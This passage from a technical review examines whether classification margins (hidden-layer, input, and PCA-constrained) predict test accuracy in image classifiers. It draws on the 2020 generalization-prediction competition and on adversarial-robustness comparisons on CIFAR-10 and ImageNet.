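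Kendall's rank correlation, introduced earlier for pairs of images, works in the same way for pairs of networks. For example, four networks might have test accuracies of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% and mean margins of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. In five of the six pairs, the more accurate network also has the larger margin. The exception is the pair with accuracies of 85% and 80%. The correlation is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

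### Hyperparameters as confounders

A measure can have a high rank correlation with generalization even if it adds no information beyond the hyperparameters. Suppose four networks were trained with small batches and four with large ones, and small batches lead to both larger margins and higher test accuracy. The margin correctly orders all 16 pairs with different batch sizes, but only six of the 12 pairs with the same batch size, which is no better than chance. The margins therefore don't help predict test accuracy once the batch sizes are known. The rank correlation is still (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57.

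The organizers therefore scored the entries by conditional mutual information, which they calculate as follows:

1. Choose some hyperparameters and group the networks by their values, so that all networks in a group share, for example, the same depth and batch size.
2. For every pair of networks in a group, record which one has the larger gap and which one has the larger value of the measure.
3. Calculate how much knowing the order by the measure reduces the uncertainty about the order by gap. Average this over the groups and divide it by the original uncertainty, so that 0 means no information and 1 means complete information.
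4. Repeat this for other choices of hyperparameters and keep the lowest result. Papers usually multiply it by 100.

In the example with eight networks, grouping by batch size gives a score of 0. The organizers limit how many hyperparameters they hold fixed at once, and Mouton always fixes two.

These scores look low compared with rank correlations. A measure that orders 75% of the pairs in every group correctly has a rank correlation of 0.5 within groups but scores 19 out of 100. At 90% correct, the score is 53. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that orders 90% of the pairs incorrectly also scores 53, because reversing it would make it 90% correct.

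The organizers took the procedure from a method for finding causal relationships. If a measure still gives information about the gap when any of the hyperparameters is fixed, the relationship between the measure and the gap cannot be fully explained by their common dependence on the hyperparameters. But some other factor could influence both.

### Hidden margins in the competition

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tested hidden margins on all eight tasks without fitted coefficients. It ranked the networks by the mean normalized margin over up to 5,000 training examples, either at the first hidden layer or averaged over all hidden layers. The last two columns give the rank correlation with test accuracy.

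| Task | Images | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | First layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67 to 86 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | SVHN (house numbers) | 54 | 70 to 95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 96 | 54 to 68 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalization | 64 | 25 to 67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58 to 74 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
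| 7 | Oxford Pets | 48 | 45 to 52 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64 | 90 to 94 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84 to 93 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | | | | 0.51 | 0.42 |

An average of 0.51 means the first-layer margin orders about three quarters of the pairs correctly. This is clearly better than chance, but far from the near-perfect fits of 2018. On Task 8, the first-layer margin does not usefully predict the generalization gap.

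How well margins predict the generalization gap depends heavily on the layer where they are measured. In 2024 Mouton compared four options on the same networks. The first layer had an average correlation of 0.51 and a conditional mutual information score of 17, compared with 0.42 and 10 for all layers, 0.37 and 7 for the first, middle and last layers together, and 0.35 and 7 for the last layer alone. The ranking varied by task. The last layer was the best of the four on Task 1, with a correlation of 0.83, but its correlation on Task 5 was 0.01. Finding that the first layer is best on average required testing all the options on networks of known accuracy, and there is no way to tell in advance which layer to use for a new collection of networks.

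### The regression on the competition's networks

Mouton also repeated the regression of Jiang and colleagues separately for each task, fitting it to two thirds of the networks and predicting the test accuracy of the rest. With five statistics from each of up to three hidden layers, R² on the held-out networks was above 0.93 for Tasks 1, 2 and 4, but only 0.24 for Task 9 and negative for Tasks 5 and 7. When Mouton added the five statistics for the input, R² for Task 9 fell to about −2,200. Only 21 networks were available to fit 20 coefficients for that task, so the regression could match their accuracies almost exactly and still predict the others very badly.

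Keeping only Q₃ and the upper fence for each hidden layer made the predictions much more stable. R² was then between 0.63 and 0.93 for six tasks, but only 0.38 for Task 7 and 0.30 for Task 8. Mouton suspects that these two remain difficult because their networks differ in test accuracy by only 7 and 3 percentage points.

The regression can succeed where a plain average fails. For Task 4, the average of the mean margins at the first, middle and last layers had a rank correlation of 0.18 with test accuracy, while the regression on the same three layers reached an R² of 0.93. The regression can give each layer its own weight, including a negative one. The margins therefore contain useful information, but extracting it requires networks from the same task whose test accuracy is already known. Anyone with the test data for that could measure a new network's accuracy directly.

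### Where hidden margins fail

One might hope to trace the failures to a particular hyperparameter. To check this, Mouton compared networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, calculated the rank correlation within each such set, and averaged the results. For the margin at the first layer:

- **Depth:** the correlation is 0.96 on Task 1 and −0.50 on Task 8.
- **Dropout:** it is 0.96 on Task 2 and −0.53 on Task 6.
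- **Weight decay:** it is 1.00 on Tasks 6 and 9 but only 0.25 on Task 4 and 0.08 on Task 7.

No single hyperparameter causes the problem in every case. Mouton concludes that how well margins predict generalization depends on the combination of architecture and dataset, and perhaps on interactions between hyperparameters that this comparison cannot detect. The comparison with DeepFool showed that more precise margins do not solve the problem either.

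Normalization may also make margins less reliable predictors of generalization. In a separate experiment, Mouton trained networks with one hidden layer of varying width on handwritten digits. The wider networks had smaller normalized hidden margins, even though they would be expected to generalize better. Without normalization, the margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width, so Mouton suspects that normalization caused the decline.

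The same experiments show that the average margin depends on what the training set contains. Mislabelled examples have small margins, which correctly indicate that the network will generalize worse. Examples whose pixels Mouton replaced with random noise also have small margins, but these wrongly suggest poor generalization. Comparing two networks by their average margins is most reliable when both were trained on the same data.

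### Margins of blended images

The winning team, Natekar and Sharma (2020), argue in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* that two networks can have equal margins on their training images but different margins on slightly changed versions of them. The network with larger margins on the changed images should generalize better. The team therefore measured hidden margins on "mixup" examples, which blend two training examples, and separately on images with altered contrast, zoom and orientation.

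On the two downloadable tasks, blending raised the conditional mutual information score from 40 to 47 for SVHN but lowered it from 1.9 to 1.1 for CIFAR-10, where neither version was very useful. For comparison, a measure that combines the layers' spectral norms with the output margin scored 5.1 on SVHN and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

On the four tasks that decided the competition, the margins of blended examples scored 14 on average and those of altered images 9. Mouton's ordinary hidden margins averaged 8 on these tasks for the first layer and 3 for all layers. Blending seems to help, although the two implementations are not directly comparable. Mouton's average over all layers scored 30 on the CIFAR-10 task where Natekar and Sharma's ordinary hidden margins scored 1.9, so details such as which layers to include can evidently matter more than blending.

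The measures also did worse on the final tasks than on the ones available during development. The average score fell from 32 to 14 for blended examples and from 30 to 9 for altered images. The drop may be partly because the final tasks were harder, but it also suggests that success on a few known tasks is a poor predictor of success on new ones.

Natekar and Sharma's best entry, which averaged 23 on the final tasks, did not use margins. It multiplied the network's error rate on blends of two images from the same class by an index of how tightly the classes cluster at a hidden layer. Mouton describes a later method that measures accuracy on artificial test images from a generative model. This method predicts test accuracy very well where enough images are available to adapt the generative model, but it amounts to making a new test set and does not show which property of the network produces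 the accuracy.

### Output margins in nearly identical networks

Generalization is easier to predict from margins when the networks differ in only one respect. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 five-layer networks with the same architecture and hyperparameters to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10. They varied only the standard deviation of the random initial weights, from 0.01 to 0.05, which led to networks with different test errors.

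One method divides each output margin by ρ, the product of the layers' norms. To see why this might work, suppose two networks have the same architecture and training loss. A standard bound on the test error has the form Aρ + ε, with the same A and ε for both networks. A may be far too large for the bound to guarantee anything, but the bound is still lower for the network with the smaller ρ, which reached the same training loss with smaller weights.

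Banburski and colleagues then sorted the training examples by normalized margin, plotted the margins as a curve and measured the area under it. Apart from the effect of a cutoff they applied, this area is the sum of all the margins, so it ranks networks the same way as the mean margin. They sorted the 100 networks into groups of ten and found that a larger average area went with a lower average test error. Networks with many examples close to the smallest margin had higher test errors on average.

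This fits the conclusion from boosting that the whole margin distribution matters, not just the smallest margin. However, averaging over groups of ten hides how often the area ranks two individual networks incorrectly. The test also avoids the main difficulty of the competition because its networks share the same depth and width, which makes their products of layer norms much easier to compare. In Jiang and colleagues' more varied collection of networks, output margins with spectral normalization reached an adjusted R² of only 0.73, even with coefficients fitted to the data.

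### How to judge a measure

The competition grew out of an earlier study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues that compared many complexity measures while controlling for hyperparameters. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that in this study, many measures taken from generalization bounds correlated negatively with generalization. These measures therefore did not rank networks correctly, which even a loose bound might have done.

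*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that the way that study evaluated measures can obscure both their failures and their successes. It proposes judging a measure by its distributional robustness, which means that the measure has to work across a range of settings and a good average cannot make up for a setting in which it fails.

For hidden margins, using only the first layer gives a higher average correlation across the competition's tasks than using all layers, 0.51 compared with 0.42. But its lowest correlation on any task is −0.07, compared with 0.13 for all layers, so using all layers is better on the worst task, though neither option is reliable. Conditional mutual information partly addresses this problem because it keeps the lowest result over the choices of hyperparameters. However, the competition then averaged these results over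 the tasks, so a high score on one dataset could still hide a failure on another.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned classifier can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, where networks have far more capacity than they need to fit their training data. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Margin bounds are computed only from the training set and the classifier, so the result applies to them.

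Suppose, for example, that two populations of images agree on the labels of the training examples but differ on many others. A network that fits the training set has the same weights and margins for both populations, and therefore the same bound. But its error may be low on one population and high on the other, in which case the bound cannot be close to both errors.

A bound can also take the learning algorithm into account, but Gastpar and colleagues show that no such bound can be uniformly tight for an algorithm that achieves good accuracy on certain distributions.

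These theorems do not rule out a margin measure that is useful for networks trained on photographs by the usual methods. Such a measure doesn't have to work for every distribution, and it can rank networks correctly without being close to their true error. But it has to rely on some assumption about the data or the training. In the regression of Jiang and colleagues, this assumption is in the coefficients, which were fitted to networks whose test accuracy on the same kind of images was already known.

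## Do networks that generalize well sit far from their boundaries?

Most attempts to predict test accuracy from margins have used margins measured in hidden layers, but resistance to small perturbations depends on the input margin. The idea that accurate networks have large input margins can mean that their margins are large compared with the distances between images, that their margins are larger than those of less accurate networks, or that the examples farthest from the boundary within one network are the easiest ones. Any of these can hold without the others. The networks below had standard training unless stated otherwise.

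### How far away the boundary is

A margin of 0.2 is large or small only relative to some other distance, such as the distance from the image to the nearest image with a different label. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) point out in *The Missing Margin* that the margin cannot exceed this distance if the network classifies both images correctly. A boundary halfway between the two images would be half that distance from each.

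If the 3,072 values of two CIFAR-10 images differ by a root mean square of 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the images is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. That is a modest difference for two unrelated photographs, and a boundary halfway between them would be about 2.8 from each.

The measured distances are far smaller. Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary around 100 test images that their standard ResNet-50 classified correctly. The accuracies under perturbation given at the start imply a median margin between 0.1 and 0.25, less than a tenth of 2.8. The true value may be even smaller.

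The boundary is farther away for handwritten digits. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, perturbations of length 2 reduced a standard network's accuracy from 98.59% to 1.77%, so about 98% of the digits it had classified correctly were within 2 of the boundary. Two digits that differ completely in 50 of their 784 pixels are about 7 apart, and a boundary halfway between them would be 3.5 from each. By this rough yardstick, margins fall short of the halfway distance by much less for digits than for photographs.

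Theunissen and colleagues also measured smaller margins on CIFAR-10 than on digits. They had expected the reverse, because Euclidean distances tend to grow with the number of dimensions. They suspect the margins are smaller because the classes in CIFAR-10 overlap more.

### A close boundary in many directions

A small margin could come from a narrow spike of the boundary that extends towards the image while the rest stays far away. To test this, Paiton and colleagues found a short perturbation that changed the prediction, then searched for another at right angles to it. They repeated this until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions for each image.

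The table shows how many of the 100 images were within a given distance of the boundary along the first, second, fifth and tenth of these directions. It includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Training | Length | First | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
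| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

With standard training, 89 images had a boundary point within 0.25 even along the tenth direction. The perturbations along the fiftieth direction were still hard to see.

The boundary could still be farther away between these directions. Paiton and colleagues combined the directions at random, 100 times for each subspace, and located the boundary along each combination by repeated halving. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, which is evidence against isolated spikes. However, they counted only crossings at valid pixel values. For the standard network, these made up as little as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces, and the boundary may be farther away in the directions left out. Fifty dimensions are also a small fraction of 3,072, so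 this result is compatible with the network's tolerance of random noise.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a much larger network, a Wide ResNet. The two architectures had similar boundary distances after standard training, and the difference between standard and adversarial training was far larger than any difference between architectures. Their digit networks show most clearly that margins can vary independently of accuracy. The standard and adversarially trained networks had almost the same test accuracy, 98.59% and 98.56%, but perturbations of length 2 reduced it to 1.77% in the standard network and 68.99% in the adversarially trained one.

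Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects boundary distance more than architecture or test accuracy does. They compared only four CIFAR-10 networks, two of them adversarially trained, which is too few to test whether accuracy and margins are related among standard networks.

### Input margins in the 2020 competition

Mouton and colleagues ranked one such collection, the 550 networks from the competition on predicting generalization, by mean input margin over up to 5,000 training images. They used both the linearized margin and their modified DeepFool. The table gives the rank correlations with test accuracy and, for the linearized margin, the conditional mutual information score, which discounts the influence of hyperparameters.

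| Task | Images | Linearized | Modified DeepFool | Score out of 100 (linearized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.1 |
| 2 | SVHN | 0.68 | 0.67 | 6.1 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.22 | 15.0 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalization | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.5 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.7 |
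| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.09 | 4.1 |

An average of 0.24 means that the network with the larger linearized margin is more accurate in 62% of pairs. The share is 84% for SVHN but only 43% for Oxford Flowers, slightly worse than chance. Within groups of similar networks, the input margin predicts accuracy on SVHN much less well. Its score is 6, far below the 19 that ordering 75% of pairs correctly within these groups would give. Much of its success on SVHN must therefore come from hyperparameters that affect both margins and accuracy.

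On the two CINIC-10 tasks, the linearized margin correlates fairly well with generalization, but the correlation drops from 0.63 to 0.22 on one and from 0.36 to −0.04 on the other when DeepFool locates actual boundary points. In these networks, the linearized margin therefore mostly reflects something other than distance to the boundary. In 2024 Mouton likewise concluded that large margins often do not correlate strongly with test performance.

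Keeping the perturbed image within the valid pixel range hardly changes the DeepFool result. The average correlation is 0.09 with or without this restriction. Mouton and colleagues explain that the boundary is usually so close to the image that the restriction rarely matters.

### Two ImageNet comparisons with opposite results

*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tested eight well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their error rates ranged from 43.2% for a version of AlexNet to 25.1% for a ResNet with 152 layers. The more accurate networks generally required larger perturbations to change their predictions. For one photograph of a tiger shark, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the perturbation had a length of 0.06 for VGG-16, 0.24 for GoogLeNet, 0.44 for ResNet-50 and 0.65 for ResNet-152.

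Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 networks and reached the opposite conclusion. AlexNet was the most robust of them, although 16 of the others were more accurate. For perturbations measured in the maximum norm, they fitted the formula

distance = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062.

For AlexNet, which has an error rate of 43.1%, this gives a distance of 0.038, or about ten steps on the 256-level brightness scale. For NASNet, the most accurate network, with an error rate of 17.3%, it gives 0.011, or about three steps. Halving the error rate lowers the distance by 0.02.

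The studies probably disagree partly because they used different attacks. Rozsa and colleagues computed a single direction from the gradient at the image and followed it until the prediction changed. Such a path can cross the boundary far from the point nearest the image. In the DeepFool experiments described earlier, a one-step gradient method needed perturbations about five times as long as DeepFool's. If the gradient is a worse guide to the nearest boundary point in more accurate networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. Su and colleagues used iterative attacks, which succeeded almost every time, and searched for the attack setting that gave the smallest perturbation.

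But Su and colleagues fitted their curves to targeted attacks, which have to make the network assign the image to a randomly chosen class. Such attacks measure the distance to that class's region. The nearest boundary may belong to another class and be much closer, so neither study measured the input margin directly.

The studies also used different images. Rozsa and colleagues used 10,000 training images that all eight networks classified correctly. This could favour the stronger networks, because an image that AlexNet only just gets right may be easy for a ResNet. Su and colleagues used 1,000 validation images and left out each network's own mistakes. But they found the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so restricting the test to such images does not explain the disagreement by itself.

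For Euclidean distances, Su and colleagues also divided each perturbation's length by the number of pixels, because the networks take images of different sizes. This puts networks with larger inputs at a disadvantage. If every pixel changes by the same amount, an image with four times as many pixels has a perturbation twice as long, but after the division its value is half that of the smaller image. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels would have made the two values equal. The trend in the maximum norm does not depend on this correction.

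A more serious problem is that the fit uses only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier, where no other network is both more accurate and more robust. Among such networks, higher accuracy always goes with lower robustness, because otherwise one of them would not be on the frontier. The direction of the curve therefore follows from the selection, and only its shape and steepness come from the data. The networks off the frontier follow the trend less closely. For example, one small MobileNet had an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but was among the most vulnerable.

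Within a family of architectures, the trend can even reverse. Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets were both slightly more robust in the maximum norm and more accurate, with accuracies of 75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8% for 50, 101 and 152 layers. This agrees with Rozsa and colleagues, whose three most accurate networks were ResNets of the same depths.

Su and colleagues used stronger attacks, so their finding about AlexNet is more credible than the opposite finding. The general rule that higher accuracy reduces robustness has much weaker support, because it rests on the selected six.

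### Later comparisons

More recent results don't show a consistent order either. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports the accuracy of four standard networks on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, with and without adversarial perturbations of size 0.25. The last column gives the accuracy with perturbations divided by the accuracy without them, so that a network does not look more robust merely because it classifies more of the original images correctly.

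| Network | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 45.9 | 58 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 51.4 | 64 |
| VGG-16 | 82.5 | 41.4 | 50 |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3 | 57.5 | 69 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is only 0.33, but without VGG-16 the more accurate network would always be the more robust one. VGG-16's position also conflicts with the results of Su and colleagues, who placed it on their frontier, where no other network was both more accurate and more robust. Here DenseNet-161 is both. The ImageNet100 version of VGG-16 has batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and the attacks and data also differ between the studies. Even the ranking of architectures therefore does not carry over reliably from one study to another.

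Accuracy and robustness are also only loosely related among networks built to be robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested such networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 4/255. A Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed images, 75.3% and 75.0%, but their robust accuracies were 38.8% and 53.6%. Comparisons across training methods tend to show a negative relationship, because robust networks are usually less accurate. The robust networks in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison had accuracies from 50% to 84%, compared with 93.58% for a standard reference network.

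Some studies find that better-trained networks are more robust, but they measure how often altered images fool a network, not its distance to the decision boundary. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with geometric masks, colour changes, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects. The rate at which these alterations fooled the networks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training data.

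Zimmerli and colleagues set no limit on the size of these changes and chose them without using the network's gradients. A mask over a photograph is a very large perturbation in Euclidean terms, and a network whose prediction doesn't change under the mask may still have a boundary 0.1 away in another direction. Their results therefore provide little evidence about input margins.

### Wider networks and longer training

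In a more controlled comparison, Theunissen and colleagues varied only the width of their networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using three random starting points for each width. They measured margins separately for each pair of classes with a constrained optimizer, which meant solving about 8.9 million optimization problems per dataset on 240 processor cores. Wider networks had both larger average margins and higher accuracy on held-out images, as the classical view of margins predicts.

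A network's margins can shrink during training while its test accuracy improves. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after every epoch, or pass through the data. In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average margin was tiny before training and jumped during the first epoch. It then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later, while the test error fell. The margin shrank less in a network trained on digits.

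Overfitting does not obviously explain the decline, because the margins shrank while the test error was still falling, and they were about the same for training and test images. The architecture does not force the decline either. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with adversarial ones, networks with the same architecture kept much larger margins. A later section discusses why ordinary training shrinks them.

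The two studies show why a single correlation between margins and accuracy can mislead. The correlation may be positive across widths and negative across epochs, so in a collection of networks that vary in both, its sign depends on which variation dominates.

### Mislabelled images and images of noise

Within one network, one might expect the largest margins to belong to the clearest examples. Theunissen and colleagues tested this by making some training examples deliberately difficult. Besides the clean data, they prepared two altered versions:

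- In one version, a share of the images received a wrong label, chosen at random.
- In the other, a share of the images kept their labels, but Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the original image replaced every pixel.

The share was 20% for digits and 10% for CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, including the altered examples. The margins cover only training images that the network assigned to their given label, so a mislabelled image counts as correct if the network reproduces the wrong label.

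Mislabeled examples and noise images both had clearly smaller margins than the unaltered examples in the same network. Training with wrong labels also made the margins of the unaltered examples much smaller than in a network trained on clean data, while training with noise images barely changed them, especially in wide networks.

Wrong labels have this effect because they can give similar images different labels. Suppose a handwritten 4 is 6 away from the nearest image of another digit and 3 away from another 4. If the second 4 is labelled 9, the network has to draw a boundary between them, and neither can have a margin above 3. Theunissen and colleagues calculated this upper limit for 10,000 images before and after changing the labels, and found that it fell sharply for many of them, including correctly labelled ones.

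They then took the 1,000 correctly labelled and the 1,000 mislabelled digits with the smallest margins in one of their largest networks. Those with the smallest margins also tended to be close to one another, as the explanation predicts. The pattern was less clear for CIFAR-10, because changing the labels lowered the upper limit for fewer images.

This explanation fails for noise images. In the digit data, they were at least 10 away from any image with a different label, which left room for very large margins. The networks' decision boundaries nevertheless lay close to them, at a similar distance from each. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that the noise images are so far from everything else that training does little to move the boundary farther away once the network has fitted them.

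The noise images also took up some of the network's capacity, which may be why they slightly reduced the margins of the unaltered images in narrow networks. This reduction disappeared in the widest networks.

For digits, wrong labels made the networks noticeably less accurate on held-out images, but noise images did not. In CIFAR-10, where the noise images were closer to the other images, they reduced accuracy too. An image with a small margin can therefore lie in a region where the classes are hard to separate, or be so unlike the rest that its margin hardly matters for new images.

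### Misclassified images

Another way to compare margins with difficulty is to look at the images a network misclassifies. The margin of such an image is the distance to the nearest point where the wrong prediction would change. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, with both standard and adversarial training. They suggest using this difference to detect errors, since the network often assigns high probabilities to its wrong answers too.

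The distance between the boundary and the misclassified images also shrank during training. Mickisch and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which penalizes wrong answers and so pushes the boundary towards the images on its wrong side. Most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one, which is consistent with the boundary approaching them gradually. When the boundary passes an image, the prediction becomes correct, but the margin is at first close to zero. These newly correct images lower the average margin of the correctly classified group, but they do not explain the whole decline, because the group's entire distribution also shifted towards smaller margins.

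## Margins along the directions in which data vary

The input margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. A new photograph differs from the training photographs in shape, pose, lighting and other ways that real photographs vary, not specifically in that direction. If the boundary is close only in directions in which real images hardly ever vary, a small input margin need not cause any test errors.

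Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. Compare two classifiers that predict the first class when their output is positive:

f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂.

Since x₂ is 0 for every training and test example, the two classifiers make the same predictions and have the same test accuracy. However, the distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary is 1 for f and 1/√101, or about 0.1, for g. Along the first coordinate, the only one in which the data vary, the distance is 1 for both.

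Images of handwritten digits also have coordinates like x₂. Mouton's example is the border pixels, which are black in every training image. Brightening them may move an image across the decision boundary, but the test set will contain no such image. Researchers call the set of inputs that can occur the data manifold, and picture it as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The argument is that the nearest point on the boundary usually lies off this surface, while test accuracy depends on where the boundary crosses it.

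### Do adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold, using data whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter. They attacked a network trained on these images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that could be made by transforming the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original image. The distance from the adversarial image to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

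No program generates all possible images of real handwritten digits, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each digit by the flat space through that digit and its 50 nearest neighbours. They again found nearly right angles.

Even a random perturbation would almost always leave the manifold at close to a right angle, because the transformations of a letter have only six parameters, while the images have 784 pixels. The perturbation's component along a six-dimensional surface would be about √(6/784), or 9%, of its length, so its distance from the surface would still be 99.6% of its length. With the 50-dimensional approximation, the distance would be about 97% of its length. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial perturbations don't follow the manifold, but not that they point away from it more than random ones do.

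In a second experiment, which bears more directly on generalization, Stutz and colleagues trained the same architecture on between 250 and 40,000 images. They then attacked the networks either by changing pixels freely or by changing only the parameters that generate the image, such as the rotation of a letter, so that the result stayed on the manifold. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. A success rate at one fixed perturbation size can miss changes in distance, but the average perturbation size for photographs of faces supported the same conclusion.

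Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalization errors, since any of them could have appeared in the test set. To that extent, their link with test error holds almost by definition. The independence of test error and ordinary robustness is an empirical finding, and it fits the mixed correlations between input margins and accuracy in the previous section. However, it applies to networks that differ only in the amount of training data. Networks with different architectures or training methods can still differ in both test error and robustness.

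How far these results apply to photographs depends on how well one knows the manifold. Except for the generated letters, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold from data, using a separate generative network for each class that turns ten numbers into an image. For digits, the on-manifold attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8. For clothing, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker, which they attributed to the generated images not being close enough to real errors. For faces, most on-manifold adversarial examples did not look realistic. The evidence is clearest for artificial data. For photographs, whether an image counts as off the manifold depends on the learned approximation.

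### Constrained margins

Mouton and colleagues use a much simpler approximation of the manifold to predict generalization. Their constrained margin is the distance to the boundary when the image may move only along a few directions in which the training images vary most. They find these directions by principal component analysis:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how the values of each pair of pixels vary together.
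2. Take its eigenvectors, in order of the variance along each. The first, p₁, is the direction in which the images vary most. The second, p₂, has the most variance of all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.
3. Keep the first m components and search for the boundary only among the points x + β₁p₁ + … + β_m p_m.

The class labels play no part in choosing the directions. The linearized margin changes in only one place. If P is the matrix whose rows are the m components, the linearized constrained margin between the predicted class i and another class j is

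(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖P(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖.

Multiplying by P projects the gradient onto the chosen directions and discards the rest. In the example at the start of this section, the first component is the x₁ axis. The gradient of g is (1, 10) and its projection is 1, so the constrained margin is 1/1 = 1. This is the same as for f, which matches the two classifiers' equal test accuracy.

A constrained margin cannot be smaller than the input margin, because it is the shortest distance over a smaller set of points. In practice it is much larger, and a linear approximation is less reliable over longer distances. Mouton and colleagues therefore use the quarter-step version of the modified DeepFool search described earlier, replacing the ordinary margin with the projected margin at each step. They stop when the distance barely changes, when the gap between the two logits stops shrinking, or after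 100 steps.

The search also clips pixel values to the range found in the data. Clipping made almost no difference for ordinary input margins, but for margins within the subspace it raised the average rank correlation with test accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66, and from 0.47 to 0.60 on the task with images of clothing. Clipping also moves the image slightly outside the chosen subspace, since a change to single pixels is generally not a combination of the m components, so the search only approximately follows the formal definition.

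To choose m, the number of components, they plot the variance of each component in descending order on a logarithmic scale and use an algorithm to find the bend in the curve, after which further components add little. This gives between three and eight components, with five for CIFAR-10 out of a possible 3,072. They chose this procedure using only Tasks 1 to 5 of the 2020 competition, so the four tasks that decided the competition remained a fair test.

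### Results on the competition's networks

The table gives the rank correlation between the mean constrained margin and test accuracy for each task. The last two columns compare conditional mutual information scores, which discount the influence of hyperparameters. The score for other measures is the highest of six on each task: three by Natekar and Sharma, two by Chuang and colleagues, and one by Schiff and colleagues (2021), based on how a network's accuracy falls as its training images are increasingly altered.

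| Task | Images | Components | Rank correlation | Score out of 100 | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.80 | 39 | 18 |
| 2 | SVHN | 3 | 0.87 | 51 | 47 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 5 | 0.67 | 21 | 47 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without batch normalization | 5 | 0.23 | 5 | 35 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 8 | 0.80 | 31 | 44 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 3 | 0.50 | 13 | 22 |
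| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 0.60 | 14 | 10 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 5 | 0.81 | 51 | 33 |

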